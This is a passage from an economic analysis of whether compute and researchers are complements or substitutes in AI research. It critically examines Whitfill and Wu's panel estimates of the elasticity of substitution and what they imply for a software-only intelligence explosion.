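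The 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that compute and labor are complements, but it does show how much the estimate depends on the unit of compute. Counting raw calculations gives 2.6, and counting what those calculations can achieve gives perhaps 1.5, which is much closer to the threshold. The second figure also depends on the assumption that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run trained models. This is plausible for tests of small changes to a model's design, but less plausible for experiments that must run at the scale of the largest models.

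Even a true σ of 0.89 would not do much to block a software-only intelligence explosion. The ceiling on research effort would be about 325 times today's level with γ at 0.5, and about 29 times with γ at two-thirds. These ceilings assume a fixed amount of effective compute. If better algorithms increase effective experiment compute, as the adjustment assumes, each improvement raises the ceiling even without more chips.

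### Later assessments and newer data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, though both are among the economists who wrote it. Apart from the quality of the data, the main reason Cunningham and colleagues give is that nobody knows whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. The estimate of 2.58 is valid only if it does not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labor, the opposite of what the total-compute estimate implies.

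Cunningham and colleagues list no newer estimate of σ in their review of the evidence, and nobody seems to have re-estimated the panel with data from after 2024. Some of the data needed to do so are now available in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a database of staff, revenue, funding and compute at many of the main developers and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

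The most useful addition would be a separate figure for experiment compute in each year. Denain and Wu's estimates cannot provide this because they cover only one period per company, and each laboratory's fixed effect would absorb a single ratio. Two or three years of figures from the same laboratory would be more useful than one year from ten.

Extending the panel past 2024 would also require measuring the research that AI systems do, since headcount no longer captures all research labor. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research. Omitting the AI systems' labor would make compute per researcher appear to rise faster than it did. Counting the chips that run these systems as experiment compute would exaggerate the rise further. If chips kept getting cheaper over the same years, both errors would raise the estimate of σ.

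## The four-lab panel with compute measured relative to the largest models

Whitfill and Wu got their second estimate, about −0.10, from the same 27 observations as the first. They changed only which input they treat as scarce, from all of a laboratory's experiment compute to the number of experiments it can run near the scale of its largest models.

A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. If so, a laboratory whose models have grown tenfold may need test runs ten times as large to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

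E = x · K / K_train

where K is experiment compute and K_train is training compute. The ratio K/K_train, or frontier-relative compute, is the number of full-size training runs the laboratory could afford purely as research. The factor x, which is at least 1, is the gain from extrapolating. If runs at a thousandth of full size accurately predict full-size results, x is 1,000.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of experiment compute and its largest model takes 100 units to train. It could repeat that training run once or, with x at 1,000, run 1,000 informative experiments of 0.1 units each. A few years later it has 1,000 units of experiment compute, but its largest model also takes 1,000 units to train. An informative experiment now takes one unit, so the laboratory can still run 1,000 of them. Its total experiment compute has grown tenfold, but E has not changed. If its staff also doubled,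 research effort under the CES formula with σ and γ at 0.5 would be 3.3 times the original level using total experiment compute as the compute input, and 1.3 times using E.

Better algorithms do not raise E in this model, because they increase effective training compute and effective experiment compute by the same factor. This assumes that the laboratory uses better algorithms to train a more capable model. If it instead used them to train an equally capable model with less compute, near-frontier experiments would need less compute and it could run more of them.

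### The second regression

One near-frontier experiment takes K_train/x units of compute, so it costs r·K_train/x. Putting E and this price into the earlier estimating equation, in place of K and r, gives

ln(E/H) = σ ln(w·x / (r·K_train)) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

Now replace E with x·K/K_train and move everything except ln(K/H) to the right:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_train + constant

The constant contains γ and x, which Whitfill and Wu assume do not change. This regression differs from the first only by controlling for training compute, which has a predicted coefficient of 1 − σ.

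To see what the control does, suppose that the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and training compute grows tenfold. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before. The two definitions imply very different changes in compute per researcher:

| σ | Change in K/H if total compute is the input | Change in K/H if near-frontier experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10-fold |
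| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 0.4-fold |

If compute per researcher rose 4.5-fold, the first definition gives a σ of about 2.2 and the second gives about 0.5. The definitions agree only at σ = 1, where training compute drops out of the equation.

In the four-lab panel, chips got much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. The labs still shifted their spending towards compute. This suggests that labor and compute are substitutes if the compute input is total compute, which was getting cheaper, but complements if it is near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive.

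### An estimate at or below zero

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10, with a clustered standard error of 0.18 and a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.42. Taken literally, the estimate means that a laboratory uses 7% less compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute and training compute stays the same. A laboratory that minimizes costs would not use less compute per researcher when compute becomes relatively cheaper.

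The CES formula also rules out a σ of −0.10, which requires a ρ of about 10.7. With any ρ above 1, mixing the two inputs costs more than using only the better one, so the laboratory would spend its whole research budget on either chips or people. Whitfill and Wu therefore treat the estimate as zero plus statistical error. If σ is zero, extra staff achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

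With the larger standard error, a conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.7. It excludes 1 but just about includes the factory value of 0.7, so even at face value the result is weaker evidence for perfect complements than for complements of some kind. The robustness checks give similar values:

| Version | Observations | σ | Clustered standard error | Monte Carlo standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
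| Full panel | 27 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | −0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 27 | 0.13 | 0.38 | not reported |

The estimate is more stable than the one based on total compute, which ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 across the same checks. Adjusting the compute price, which lowered the earlier estimate to 0.89, makes almost no difference here. The version with local wages is less reliable than before. Economists usually want an F-statistic, which measures how well the predictor works, of at least 10. The F-statistic for local wages was 125 in the first regression but only 9.9 in the second, because training compute already accounts for much of the variation in relative prices.

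### How the constant ratio affects the estimate

The stability is less reassuring than it looks because Whitfill and Wu set K to one-third of K_train throughout the panel. This in effect assumes that E, one of the two inputs, stayed constant for a decade. They warn in a footnote that this assumption could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Since ln K is just ln K_train minus a constant, the equation they fit is

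ln K_train − ln H = firm constant + σ ln(w/r) + β ln K_train + error

where β is the coefficient on the control. Subtracting ln K_train from both sides and reversing the signs gives

ln H = firm constant − σ ln(w/r) + (1 − β) ln K_train + error

Both equations give exactly the same estimate of σ, but the second does not include experiment compute. The estimate comes from headcounts and shows whether a laboratory had fewer staff than its training compute would predict in years when staff were expensive relative to chips. An estimate of −0.10 means that it had very slightly more staff than predicted in those years.

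The regression can estimate σ as zero even when its true value is high. Suppose a laboratory never changes its staff and buys more compute mainly because chips get cheaper. Total compute is the true input, and the true σ is 2.58. Training compute also varies a little for other reasons, and experiment compute is always a third of training compute. Because H is constant, ln(K/H) moves one for one with ln K_train. The regression therefore gives a β of exactly 1 and a σ of exactly 0, whatever the true σ is.

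The laboratories hired rapidly, but the estimate will still be near zero if their staff growth roughly matched the growth in training compute and was otherwise unrelated to prices. A laboratory might also respond to cheaper chips by running more experiments for each final training run. This is one of the main ways it could substitute compute for labor, but the constant ratio removes it from the data.

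The added control makes the theory testable. If near-frontier experiments are the right input, β should equal 1 − σ, or about 1.10 at the estimated σ. Whitfill and Wu report neither β nor a test of this prediction. But the prediction very likely fails, because a β of 1.10 in the headcount equation implies that a laboratory's staff shrinks slightly as its training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year for staff and four- to fivefold a year for the field's training compute, which implies a β of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

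We can also require β to equal 1 − σ. On steady trends, σ is then the growth rate of headcount divided by the growth rate of the cost of a near-frontier experiment relative to wages. With constant wages and chip prices, σ would be between about 0.4 and 0.8, and falling chip prices would raise it. These are poor estimates too, because they assume that relative prices explain all hiring and that E is constant. But they suggest that, if the theory is applied consistently, labor and compute are moderate complements in these data, more like factory workers and machines than like inputs that work only in fixed proportions.

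### The ratio in real laboratories

The finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 depends on what those runs cost. In October 2025, Epoch AI published cost estimates for the models OpenAI released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of the released models. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion R&D total. The central estimate for all the released models together is about $500 million.

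The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. It is uncertain because it includes projections for the last quarter. If most of the remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, experiment compute was about nine times training compute.

Changes in the ratio affect σ, but its size does not. OpenAI's ratio probably changed soon after the panel ends. If its final runs in 2025 cost the same as in 2024, while R&D compute spending rose to the roughly $9 billion Epoch AI reports, the ratio would have risen from about 9 to about 17, but Whitfill and Wu's method would have shown no change.

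Developers who publish their own records give firmer figures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final training runs took about 1.5 million hours and development took 6.8 million, out of a total of 13.2 million that also includes data generation. The largest pretraining run took about 1.05 million hours, so development used about 6.5 times as much compute as that run. This ratio is literally frontier-relative compute, with the developer's own largest model as the frontier.

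The ratio can also vary a lot within one project. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the development of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final run used between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and the phase of training. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the newer parts, which suggests that a laboratory needs more experiments per final run when it tries something unfamiliar. The heaviest 13% of runs used 89% of the compute, while the 42% that took less than a chip-day used almost none, though small runs are clearly useful for debugging.

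### Whether useful experiments grow with the models

Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to prefer the second definition. If total compute were the right input, they argue, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on relative prices, yet the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. In an earlier draft, they said they would choose the second definition if they had to, and that compute could therefore be a major bottleneck. They also conceded that this reasoning was far from conclusive, because an extra control can increase the bias if both definitions are wrong. In the paper, they leave the choice open and note that the data for the total-compute definition are relatively better.

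The reason is even weaker than they conceded, because the control is part of the variable it is supposed to explain. For the hypothetical lab with constant staff, total compute was the right input by assumption, yet the coefficient still fell from 2.58 to 0. Better evidence has to come from research itself, particularly from how often small experiments give misleading results.

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the benefits of the most valuable improvements become apparent only at scale. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce, and saw its benefits only as models grew. He and his colleagues also tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three of these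 work at any scale, and together they cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

Josephson also replies to Tom Davidson's case for extrapolating from small runs. He calls it a fair point, but suspects that what counts as a small run at a leading laboratory has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. If these mid-scale runs grew as fast as the largest models, x stayed constant and E is the right measure, even though laboratories rarely run full-size experiments. If they grew more slowly, x rose, and part of what Whitfill and Wu's regression measures as a response to prices would actually be better extrapolation,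 an example of the wider problem of biased technical change.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the value of an improvement depends on scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100.

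They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, a Transformer's error was inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.093, and an LSTM's to compute to the power 0.067. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale: an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, out of a total reduction of 3,360 from all the innovations they considered.

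Another factor of 3.7 came from correcting a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Together the two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements less valuable and also harder to discover, because an important idea can show only a modest gain in a small test.

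Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured small-scale results fixed, changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Most of the gains depend on scale throughout that range.

But the same experiments also support the case for extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's steeper improvement in three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Researchers who test an idea at several small sizes, rather than only one, can sometimes see that its advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues had the benefit of already knowing which architecture had won. Extrapolation went wrong with the budget rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, partly on the basis of models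 that were too small, and DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022. The value of x evidently differs between research questions, and researchers may not know it until they have run the large experiment.

The results also do not clearly favor E over total compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to spot, because the gain over a well-tuned older method stands out more. Even a bad implementation of the Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. This effect depends on an experiment's absolute size, not its size relative to the largest model. If a laboratory's compute and models both grow tenfold, it can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, but each is ten times larger and may reveal ideas that the old ones could not. E counts the old and new experiments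 as equal. Total compute, however, does not account for the new questions a laboratory has to settle when its models get larger.

A compromise would be to assume that the size of useful experiments grows more slowly than that of the largest models. The input would then be K/K_train^κ, where κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1. This equals total compute when κ is 0 and frontier-relative compute when κ is 1. With κ at 0.5, the laboratory whose compute and models both grew tenfold could run about 3.2 times as many useful experiments. Laboratories could estimate κ from their own records by finding the smallest experiment that would have correctly settled each major design decision and comparing its size across generations of models. If that size grew fivefold while the largest models grew tenfold, κ would be about 0.7.

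## What the panel data can and cannot identify

Both panel regressions assume that the other factors that changed compute per employee between 2014 and 2024 were unrelated to the wage relative to the price of compute. That assumption could fail whichever compute input is used, even if every number in the panel were accurate.

### Better methods and higher wages

Whitfill and Wu describe in an appendix one way the regression could give a misleading result. Suppose researchers develop better ways of working, such as tools that let one person supervise a hundred experiments instead of ten. Laboratories compete harder for people who can do this, so wages rise. Each person also uses more chips, so compute per employee rises too. The regression would then show compute per employee responding strongly to wages, even if no laboratory had replaced any researchers with chips.

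This problem, which economists call endogeneity, can also work in the opposite direction. The leading laboratories recruit from a small pool of people, so if they all expand their research staff, they bid up wages while compute per employee falls. If they all rush to buy chips, the rental price of compute rises along with compute per employee. Either pattern makes the estimate of σ too low, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

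Better research methods alone can't explain an estimate of 2.58. Suppose a new method doubles each researcher's productivity, and wages double to match. A unit of effective labor then costs the same as before, so a laboratory has no reason to change how much compute it uses per unit. Because each employee now supplies twice as many units, compute per employee doubles along with the wage, and the estimated slope is 1 whatever the true σ is. Changes of this kind bias an estimate towards 1, as Oberfield and Raval feared with their factory data. They can't raise it above 1 unless researchers' need for compute grows faster than their pay.

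Whitfill and Wu address this with an instrument, a variable that shifts the price but has no other connection to the outcome. They use the local wage for skilled workers, converted at the exchange rate, because an AI laboratory has to pay more where other employers pay more. They first predict each laboratory's relative price from the local wage, then estimate σ using only the part of the price that the wage predicts. The resulting estimate is 2.77 with total compute as the input (F-statistic 125) and 0.13 with near-frontier experiments (F-statistic 9.9).

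The instrumented estimates are close to the originals, but they would be close even if the instrument had removed no bias. Relative wages rose in the panel mainly because chips got cheaper, which high pay in San Francisco or London did not cause. The F-statistic of 125 is probably high because local wages and relative wages both rose over the decade.

Suppose local wages rise by 0.03 log points a year, or about 3%. The relative price of labor rises by 0.4 log points, or about 1.5-fold, and compute per employee rises by 1.03 log points, or 2.8-fold. In the first step, the relative price rises 13 times as fast as local wages, and compute per employee 34 times as fast. Dividing the second figure by the first, before rounding, gives 2.58, the same ratio as in the ordinary regression, because the growth of local wages cancels out. Any variable that rises steadily, including the calendar year,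 would give the same answer.

This is easy to check. If local wages affect relative prices only through the laboratory's own pay, a 1% rise in local wages should raise the relative price of labor by about 1%, not 13%. Whitfill and Wu report the F-statistics but not the coefficient needed for this check.

The instrument also has to satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means local wages must affect compute per employee only through relative prices. Whitfill and Wu argue that wage trends in one area are unlikely to change a global company's research technology quickly. That seems reasonable over a year or two, but the panel covers eleven years. A technology boom in San Francisco could raise local engineers' pay and also give investors more money to spend on chips for AI laboratories. Oberfield and Raval distrusted local wages for a similar reason, so they used climate and outside employers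 to predict them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also share a labor market, so the instrument can follow at most three different paths over time across the four laboratories. Its most convincing variation may come from exchange rates. The pound fell sharply around Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, which made DeepMind's London staff cheaper in dollars for reasons unrelated to AI. But OpenAI's data begin in 2016, so there is almost no data from before the fall with which to compare DeepMind and OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu write that they are still thinking about better instruments.

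### When technology favors one input

*Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) showed that, in general, σ cannot be separated from the bias of technical change without further assumptions. Technical change is biased when it alters how much a firm wants of one input relative to the other at given prices.

The CES formula shows why. Give compute and labor efficiency terms, e_K and e_L, that can change every year:

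F = (γ(e_K·K)^ρ + (1 − γ)(e_L·L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose an economist observes output, both inputs and both marginal products. The marginal products determine s, compute's share of the value of output. For any σ other than exactly 1, the economist can then solve for the two efficiency terms:

e_K = (F/K)·(s/γ)^(1/ρ)

e_L = (F/L)·((1 − s)/(1 − γ))^(1/ρ)

With these values the formula fits every observation exactly. A different σ gives a different history of e_K and e_L but fits equally well. More years of data do not help, because each year adds two unknowns as well as two pieces of information. The four-lab panel is less informative than the imaginary economist's data because it has no measure of research output.

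Assumptions about technical change therefore strongly affect estimates of σ. Oberfield and Raval recount that Berndt (1976) found an elasticity of 1 between capital and labor in US data by assuming that technical change favored neither input. Later work that allowed for biased technical change found values from 0.5 to 0.9.

For AI laboratories, the most important bias probably comes from the size of experiments. Let N be the compute that one useful experiment needs, whether or not it grows in step with the largest models. Putting N in place of training compute in the second panel regression gives

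ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln N + constant

The total-compute regression leaves out N. If N and relative wages both follow steady trends, the regression returns

σ + (1 − σ) × (growth of N) / (growth of w/r)

Suppose the true σ is 0.5, so that labor and compute are complements. Wages rise by 0.4 log points a year relative to the price of compute, and N rises by 1.6, or about fivefold. Compute per employee then grows by 0.5 × 0.4 from the change in prices and 0.5 × 1.6 from the larger experiments, a total of 1.0. The regression divides 1.0 by 0.4 and gives 2.5, which is the true 0.5 plus a bias of 0.5 × 4 from the larger experiments. This is almost exactly Whitfill and Wu's estimate, even though a fixed stock of chips does cap research effort in this example.

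These numbers are plausible, since the training compute of the field's models has grown four- to fivefold a year. But very different values of σ can produce the same estimate if the trend in N is different. The next table holds the trend in relative wages at 0.4 and shows, for each trend in N, the σ that would make the regression return 2.58.

| Compute needed for a useful experiment | True σ behind an estimate of 2.58 |
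|---|---|
| Falls 65% a year | 1.4 |
| Stays the same | 2.6 |
| Rises 20% a year | 3.9 |
| Doubles every year | None |
| Triples every year | 0.1 |
| Rises fivefold a year | 0.5 |
| Rises tenfold a year | 0.7 |

If N doubles every year, no elasticity of substitution (σ) fits the data. Useful experiments would be getting more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories would be running more of them per researcher, which a cost-minimizing laboratory would not do. Otherwise, the estimate is compatible with strong complements, strong substitutes and much in between.

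*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on Whitfill and Wu in this conditional way. It says the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It also describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and calls for more data. The condition is the right one, since proportional growth would put N in the lower rows of the table. But "not possible" is a strong conclusion to draw from this panel, even when qualified by "suggest".

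### Leaving out better algorithms

The first row of the table covers better algorithms. If researchers keep testing models of the same capability, each gain in algorithmic efficiency, A, reduces the compute that a test needs. Leaving A out of the regression then biases the estimate of σ away from 1. If the true σ is above 1, the estimate is too high, because part of the growth in compute per employee is a response to a price fall that the rental rates do not show. If the true σ is below 1, the estimate is too low.

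Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 only partly corrects for this, and the full correction gives about 1.5. The table's 1.4 comes from nearly the same rate of progress with a slightly different price trend.

Another weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had to assume a history for A, because nobody outside the laboratories observes their algorithmic efficiency year by year. Cunningham and colleagues list its growth rate among the biggest unknowns. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant doubling time, which makes the logarithm of A a straight line over time. Including that line in the regression adds no evidence about how laboratories respond to prices, so the small standard error of 0.10 mostly reflects how precisely the calculation reproduces the assumption.

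Better algorithms lower N only when researchers test models of a fixed capability rather than models that match the latest ones. A laboratory probably does both, and the mix may have changed since 2014.

Econometricians disagree about how far better methods can help. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* challenges the view that σ and biased technical change cannot be estimated together. Its simulations favor estimating the production function jointly with the equations for input choices, and measuring inputs relative to a baseline point. Oberfield and Raval are more pessimistic. They conclude from this kind of work that the true σ is hard to recover even when technical change follows a simple path. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that assuming the wrong path can bias the estimate substantially.

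For AI laboratories, the joint approach would require a yearly measure of research output. The input equation would still need some restriction on how N changes, and a steady trend poorly describes a decade in which laboratories moved from game-playing systems to large language models. A better solution is to use a change in the price of compute that is unrelated to research needs, such as one laboratory losing a favorable cloud contract while its competitors kept theirs. One such episode, with good records of what the laboratory did next, could be more informative than several extra years of panel data.

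### Four laboratories and a shared trend

Whitfill and Wu cluster the standard errors by firm because their 27 observations are not independent. Clustering adds up each firm's errors and uses the spread of those totals to estimate the uncertainty in σ. This works well with many firms, but here there are only four totals, and DeepMind and OpenAI supply most of the data behind them.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few firms, because they are calculated from the distances between the observations and the fitted line, and least squares picks the line that keeps those distances small. A common partial correction is to base confidence intervals on a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of firms minus one. With four firms, a 95% interval then extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution.

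| Input | Estimate | 95% interval, clustered errors | 95% interval, Monte Carlo errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 2.58 | 1.5 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 4.7 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.7 to 0.5 | −1.4 to 1.2 |

If the data are accurate, the two estimates still look different from 1. Once the intervals allow for errors in the data, both include 1 and the factory value of 0.7. The correction is rough, particularly for the Monte Carlo errors, but the corrected intervals are surely closer to the truth than the conventional ones.

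A stricter method is the wild cluster bootstrap, which assumes the value of σ being tested, then creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of each laboratory's errors. Four laboratories allow only 16 combinations of signs, which come in mirror-image pairs, so the smallest p-value a two-sided test can reach is 2/16, or 0.125. With four laboratories, this version of the test could not reject σ = 1 at the usual 5% level, whatever the data.

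The effective number of laboratories may be even smaller. Clustering by firm assumes that one firm's errors are unrelated to another's, but all four companies saw larger models succeed, and they mostly bought chips from the same supplier. If the same discovery led them all to raise compute per employee, the four increases are effectively a single observation.

Year effects, a separate constant for each year, would remove anything that affected all the laboratories equally. Whitfill and Wu don't report a version with them. Year effects would remove the main source of bias, the common growth in N, but also most of the fall in chip prices, which the estimate mainly relies on. DeepMind is the only laboratory in the panel in 2014 and 2015, so those years would contribute nothing. The estimate would depend on differences between laboratories in the same year, such as whether one paid more or used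 newer chips, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess those details.

A less demanding check would give each laboratory its own linear trend and test whether compute per employee rose faster than usual in years when wages rose faster than usual relative to the price of compute. If σ stayed near 2.6, the case that labor and compute are substitutes would be much stronger. I expect the estimate would become very imprecise.

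Publishing a separate slope for each laboratory would also help. DeepMind's is 2.30 with total compute as the input. OpenAI's would be the only other one worth much attention, because Anthropic's would rest on three years of data and DeepSeek's on two, and a line always fits two points exactly.

### Errors in the inputs and prices

The panel's compute figures are far too low. One reader of the draft calculated that the data for 2023 and 2024 imply about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations of research compute at OpenAI, which would cost about $30 million. OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The panel therefore seems to omit more than 95% of the compute it should measure.

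Whitfill and Wu have a good reply. If true experiment compute is always q times the recorded amount, the slope is the same whether the error is 10% or 33-fold. Each laboratory has its own constant, so q can even differ between laboratories. The size of their one-third ratio is harmless for the same reason.

The reply fails if q, the ratio of true to recorded experiment compute, changes along with relative prices, which would happen if both simply had a trend. Suppose OpenAI's q rose from 3 in 2016 to 33 in 2024, while relative wages rose by 0.4 log points a year. The correct total-compute slope would then be about 3.3 instead of 2.58. If q had instead fallen from 100 to 33, the correct slope would be about 2.2.

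The first pattern seems more likely for recent years, because laboratories now spend heavily on synthetic data, unreleased models and other work that a list of released models does not cover. Early gaps could also be large, since a group like DeepMind in 2014 ran many small projects that never produced a notable model. These errors could move the first estimate considerably, but only a very steep fall in q would bring that estimate below 1.

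Errors in pay matter in a similar way. If equity became a larger part of pay as valuations rose, salary's share fell instead of staying at 40%, and true wages grew faster than the panel shows. If relative wages rose by 0.5 log points a year instead of 0.4, the same growth in compute per employee would give a σ of 2.1. Hidden discounts on compute would have the same effect if they grew over time. For example, Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic may have come with compute at a non-market price.

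Headcount errors cause a subtler problem called division bias. Whitfill and Wu divide by headcount to get both compute per employee and the 13 wages that come from financial statements. If PitchBook's headcount is 10% too high in some year, the wage and compute per employee both come out about 9% too low. This creates a false relationship with a slope of 1, which pulls the estimate towards 1. Oberfield and Raval avoided the problem by taking local wages and plants' wage bills from different sources.

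The Monte Carlo standard errors do not cover most of these risks, because they allow only for random noise, whereas the damaging errors drift in one direction for years. Some of the standard errors are also odd. In the total-compute check from 2020 onward, the standard error that allows for bad data is 0.63, slightly below the 0.67 for the one that does not.

Better accounts from the companies would solve much of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues list how R&D spending is split among people, data, experiments and inference as another of the biggest unknowns. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report similar figures, partly to find out whether compute is a bottleneck. A consistent series would remove the need to assume a constant ratio between experiment compute and training compute, but it would not show how N has changed.

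### The cost of hiring quickly

The estimating equation assumes that a laboratory can hire as many researchers as it wants at the going wage. In practice, someone has to find, interview and train them, and a team that doubles every year may run out of experienced managers. The true cost of one more researcher is then w(1 + τ), where τ is the extra cost of hiring as a fraction of the wage. The correct equation has an additional term:

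ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(1 + τ) + constant

If τ rose during the rapid hiring of the early 2020s, laboratories would have used more compute per employee than wages alone justified, and the regression would overestimate σ. A gap between what laboratories spend on each input and what they believe more of it would add may indicate such labor costs beyond wages.

This bias is probably modest over the whole panel. Suppose the true σ is 0.7 and relative wages rise by 3.2 log points over eight years. If hiring costs grow from zero to the size of the wage, the true cost of a researcher doubles relative to the wage, but the estimate rises only from 0.7 to 0.85. For the estimate to reach 2.58, that cost would have to grow more than 5,000-fold relative to the wage. Over the four years from 2020 to 2024, the same doubling would raise the estimate from 0.7 to 1.0. The bias therefore matters more for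 Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 1.49 for that period, which was already close to the threshold.

Delays in adjusting either input have a less predictable effect. If a laboratory is growing fast and can rent chips in a week but needs months to recruit, its compute per employee will temporarily rise above its long-run level. If it is waiting for a data center, the ratio will fall below that level. A laboratory that takes years to reorganize after a price change will also show a smaller response at first, so yearly data can understate the long-run σ. The factories Oberfield and Raval studied had decades to adjust to wage gaps that barely changed, while AI laboratories have never had a comparably settled period.

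Whitfill has accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips could bias the results, and suggested adding the previous year's labor as a control. This would capture some of the delay in hiring, but it would remove each laboratory's first year of data. DeepSeek would then have only one observation, which its own constant would fit exactly, so the estimates would in effect rest on the other three laboratories.

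## What laboratories' hiring and spending imply

Laboratories' budgets also provide evidence. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, its budget shares in a single year give γ, and changes in those shares as prices move can in principle give σ.

### From budget shares to output elasticities

Suppose a laboratory minimizes its cost, rK + wL, while reaching a target level of research effort, F. At the cheapest mix,

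r = μ·F_K and w = μ·F_L

where F_K is the extra effort from one more unit of compute, F_L is the extra effort from one more unit of labor, and μ (mu) is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiply the first equation by K and the second by L, and compute's share of the budget, s, is

s = rK / (rK + wL) = F_K·K / (F_K·K + F_L·L)

If doubling both inputs doubles F, the last denominator equals F by Euler's theorem, so the share is F_K·K/F, the output elasticity of compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the doubling assumption is harmless because any diminishing returns can be modeled in the later step that turns research effort into better algorithms.

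For the CES formula, the shares satisfy

s/(1 − s) = (γ/(1 − γ)) · (K/L)^ρ

K/L is 1 today, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so compute's share of the budget today equals γ whatever σ is. Dividing the equation for one year by the equation for another removes γ and leaves ρ. If compute per researcher doubles and compute's share falls from a half to a third, ρ is −1 and σ is 0.5. If the share rises to 59% instead, σ is 2. This estimate of σ is valid only if changing prices caused the shift and the technology stayed the same, the same assumption that made the panel regressions so difficult.

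### What the accounts show

The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. By these figures, compute made up 59% of the combined spending. But salaries leave out stock. If salary is 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, labor cost $1.75 billion and compute's share was 36%. The $1 billion is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final training runs. Using that figure and counting only salaries, compute's share is 87%. An older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, lies between these extremes.

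Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's chip capacity has grown more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's staff grew two- to threefold a year, like those of the leading laboratories in general, its compute per employee rose between 1.3- and 2-fold a year.

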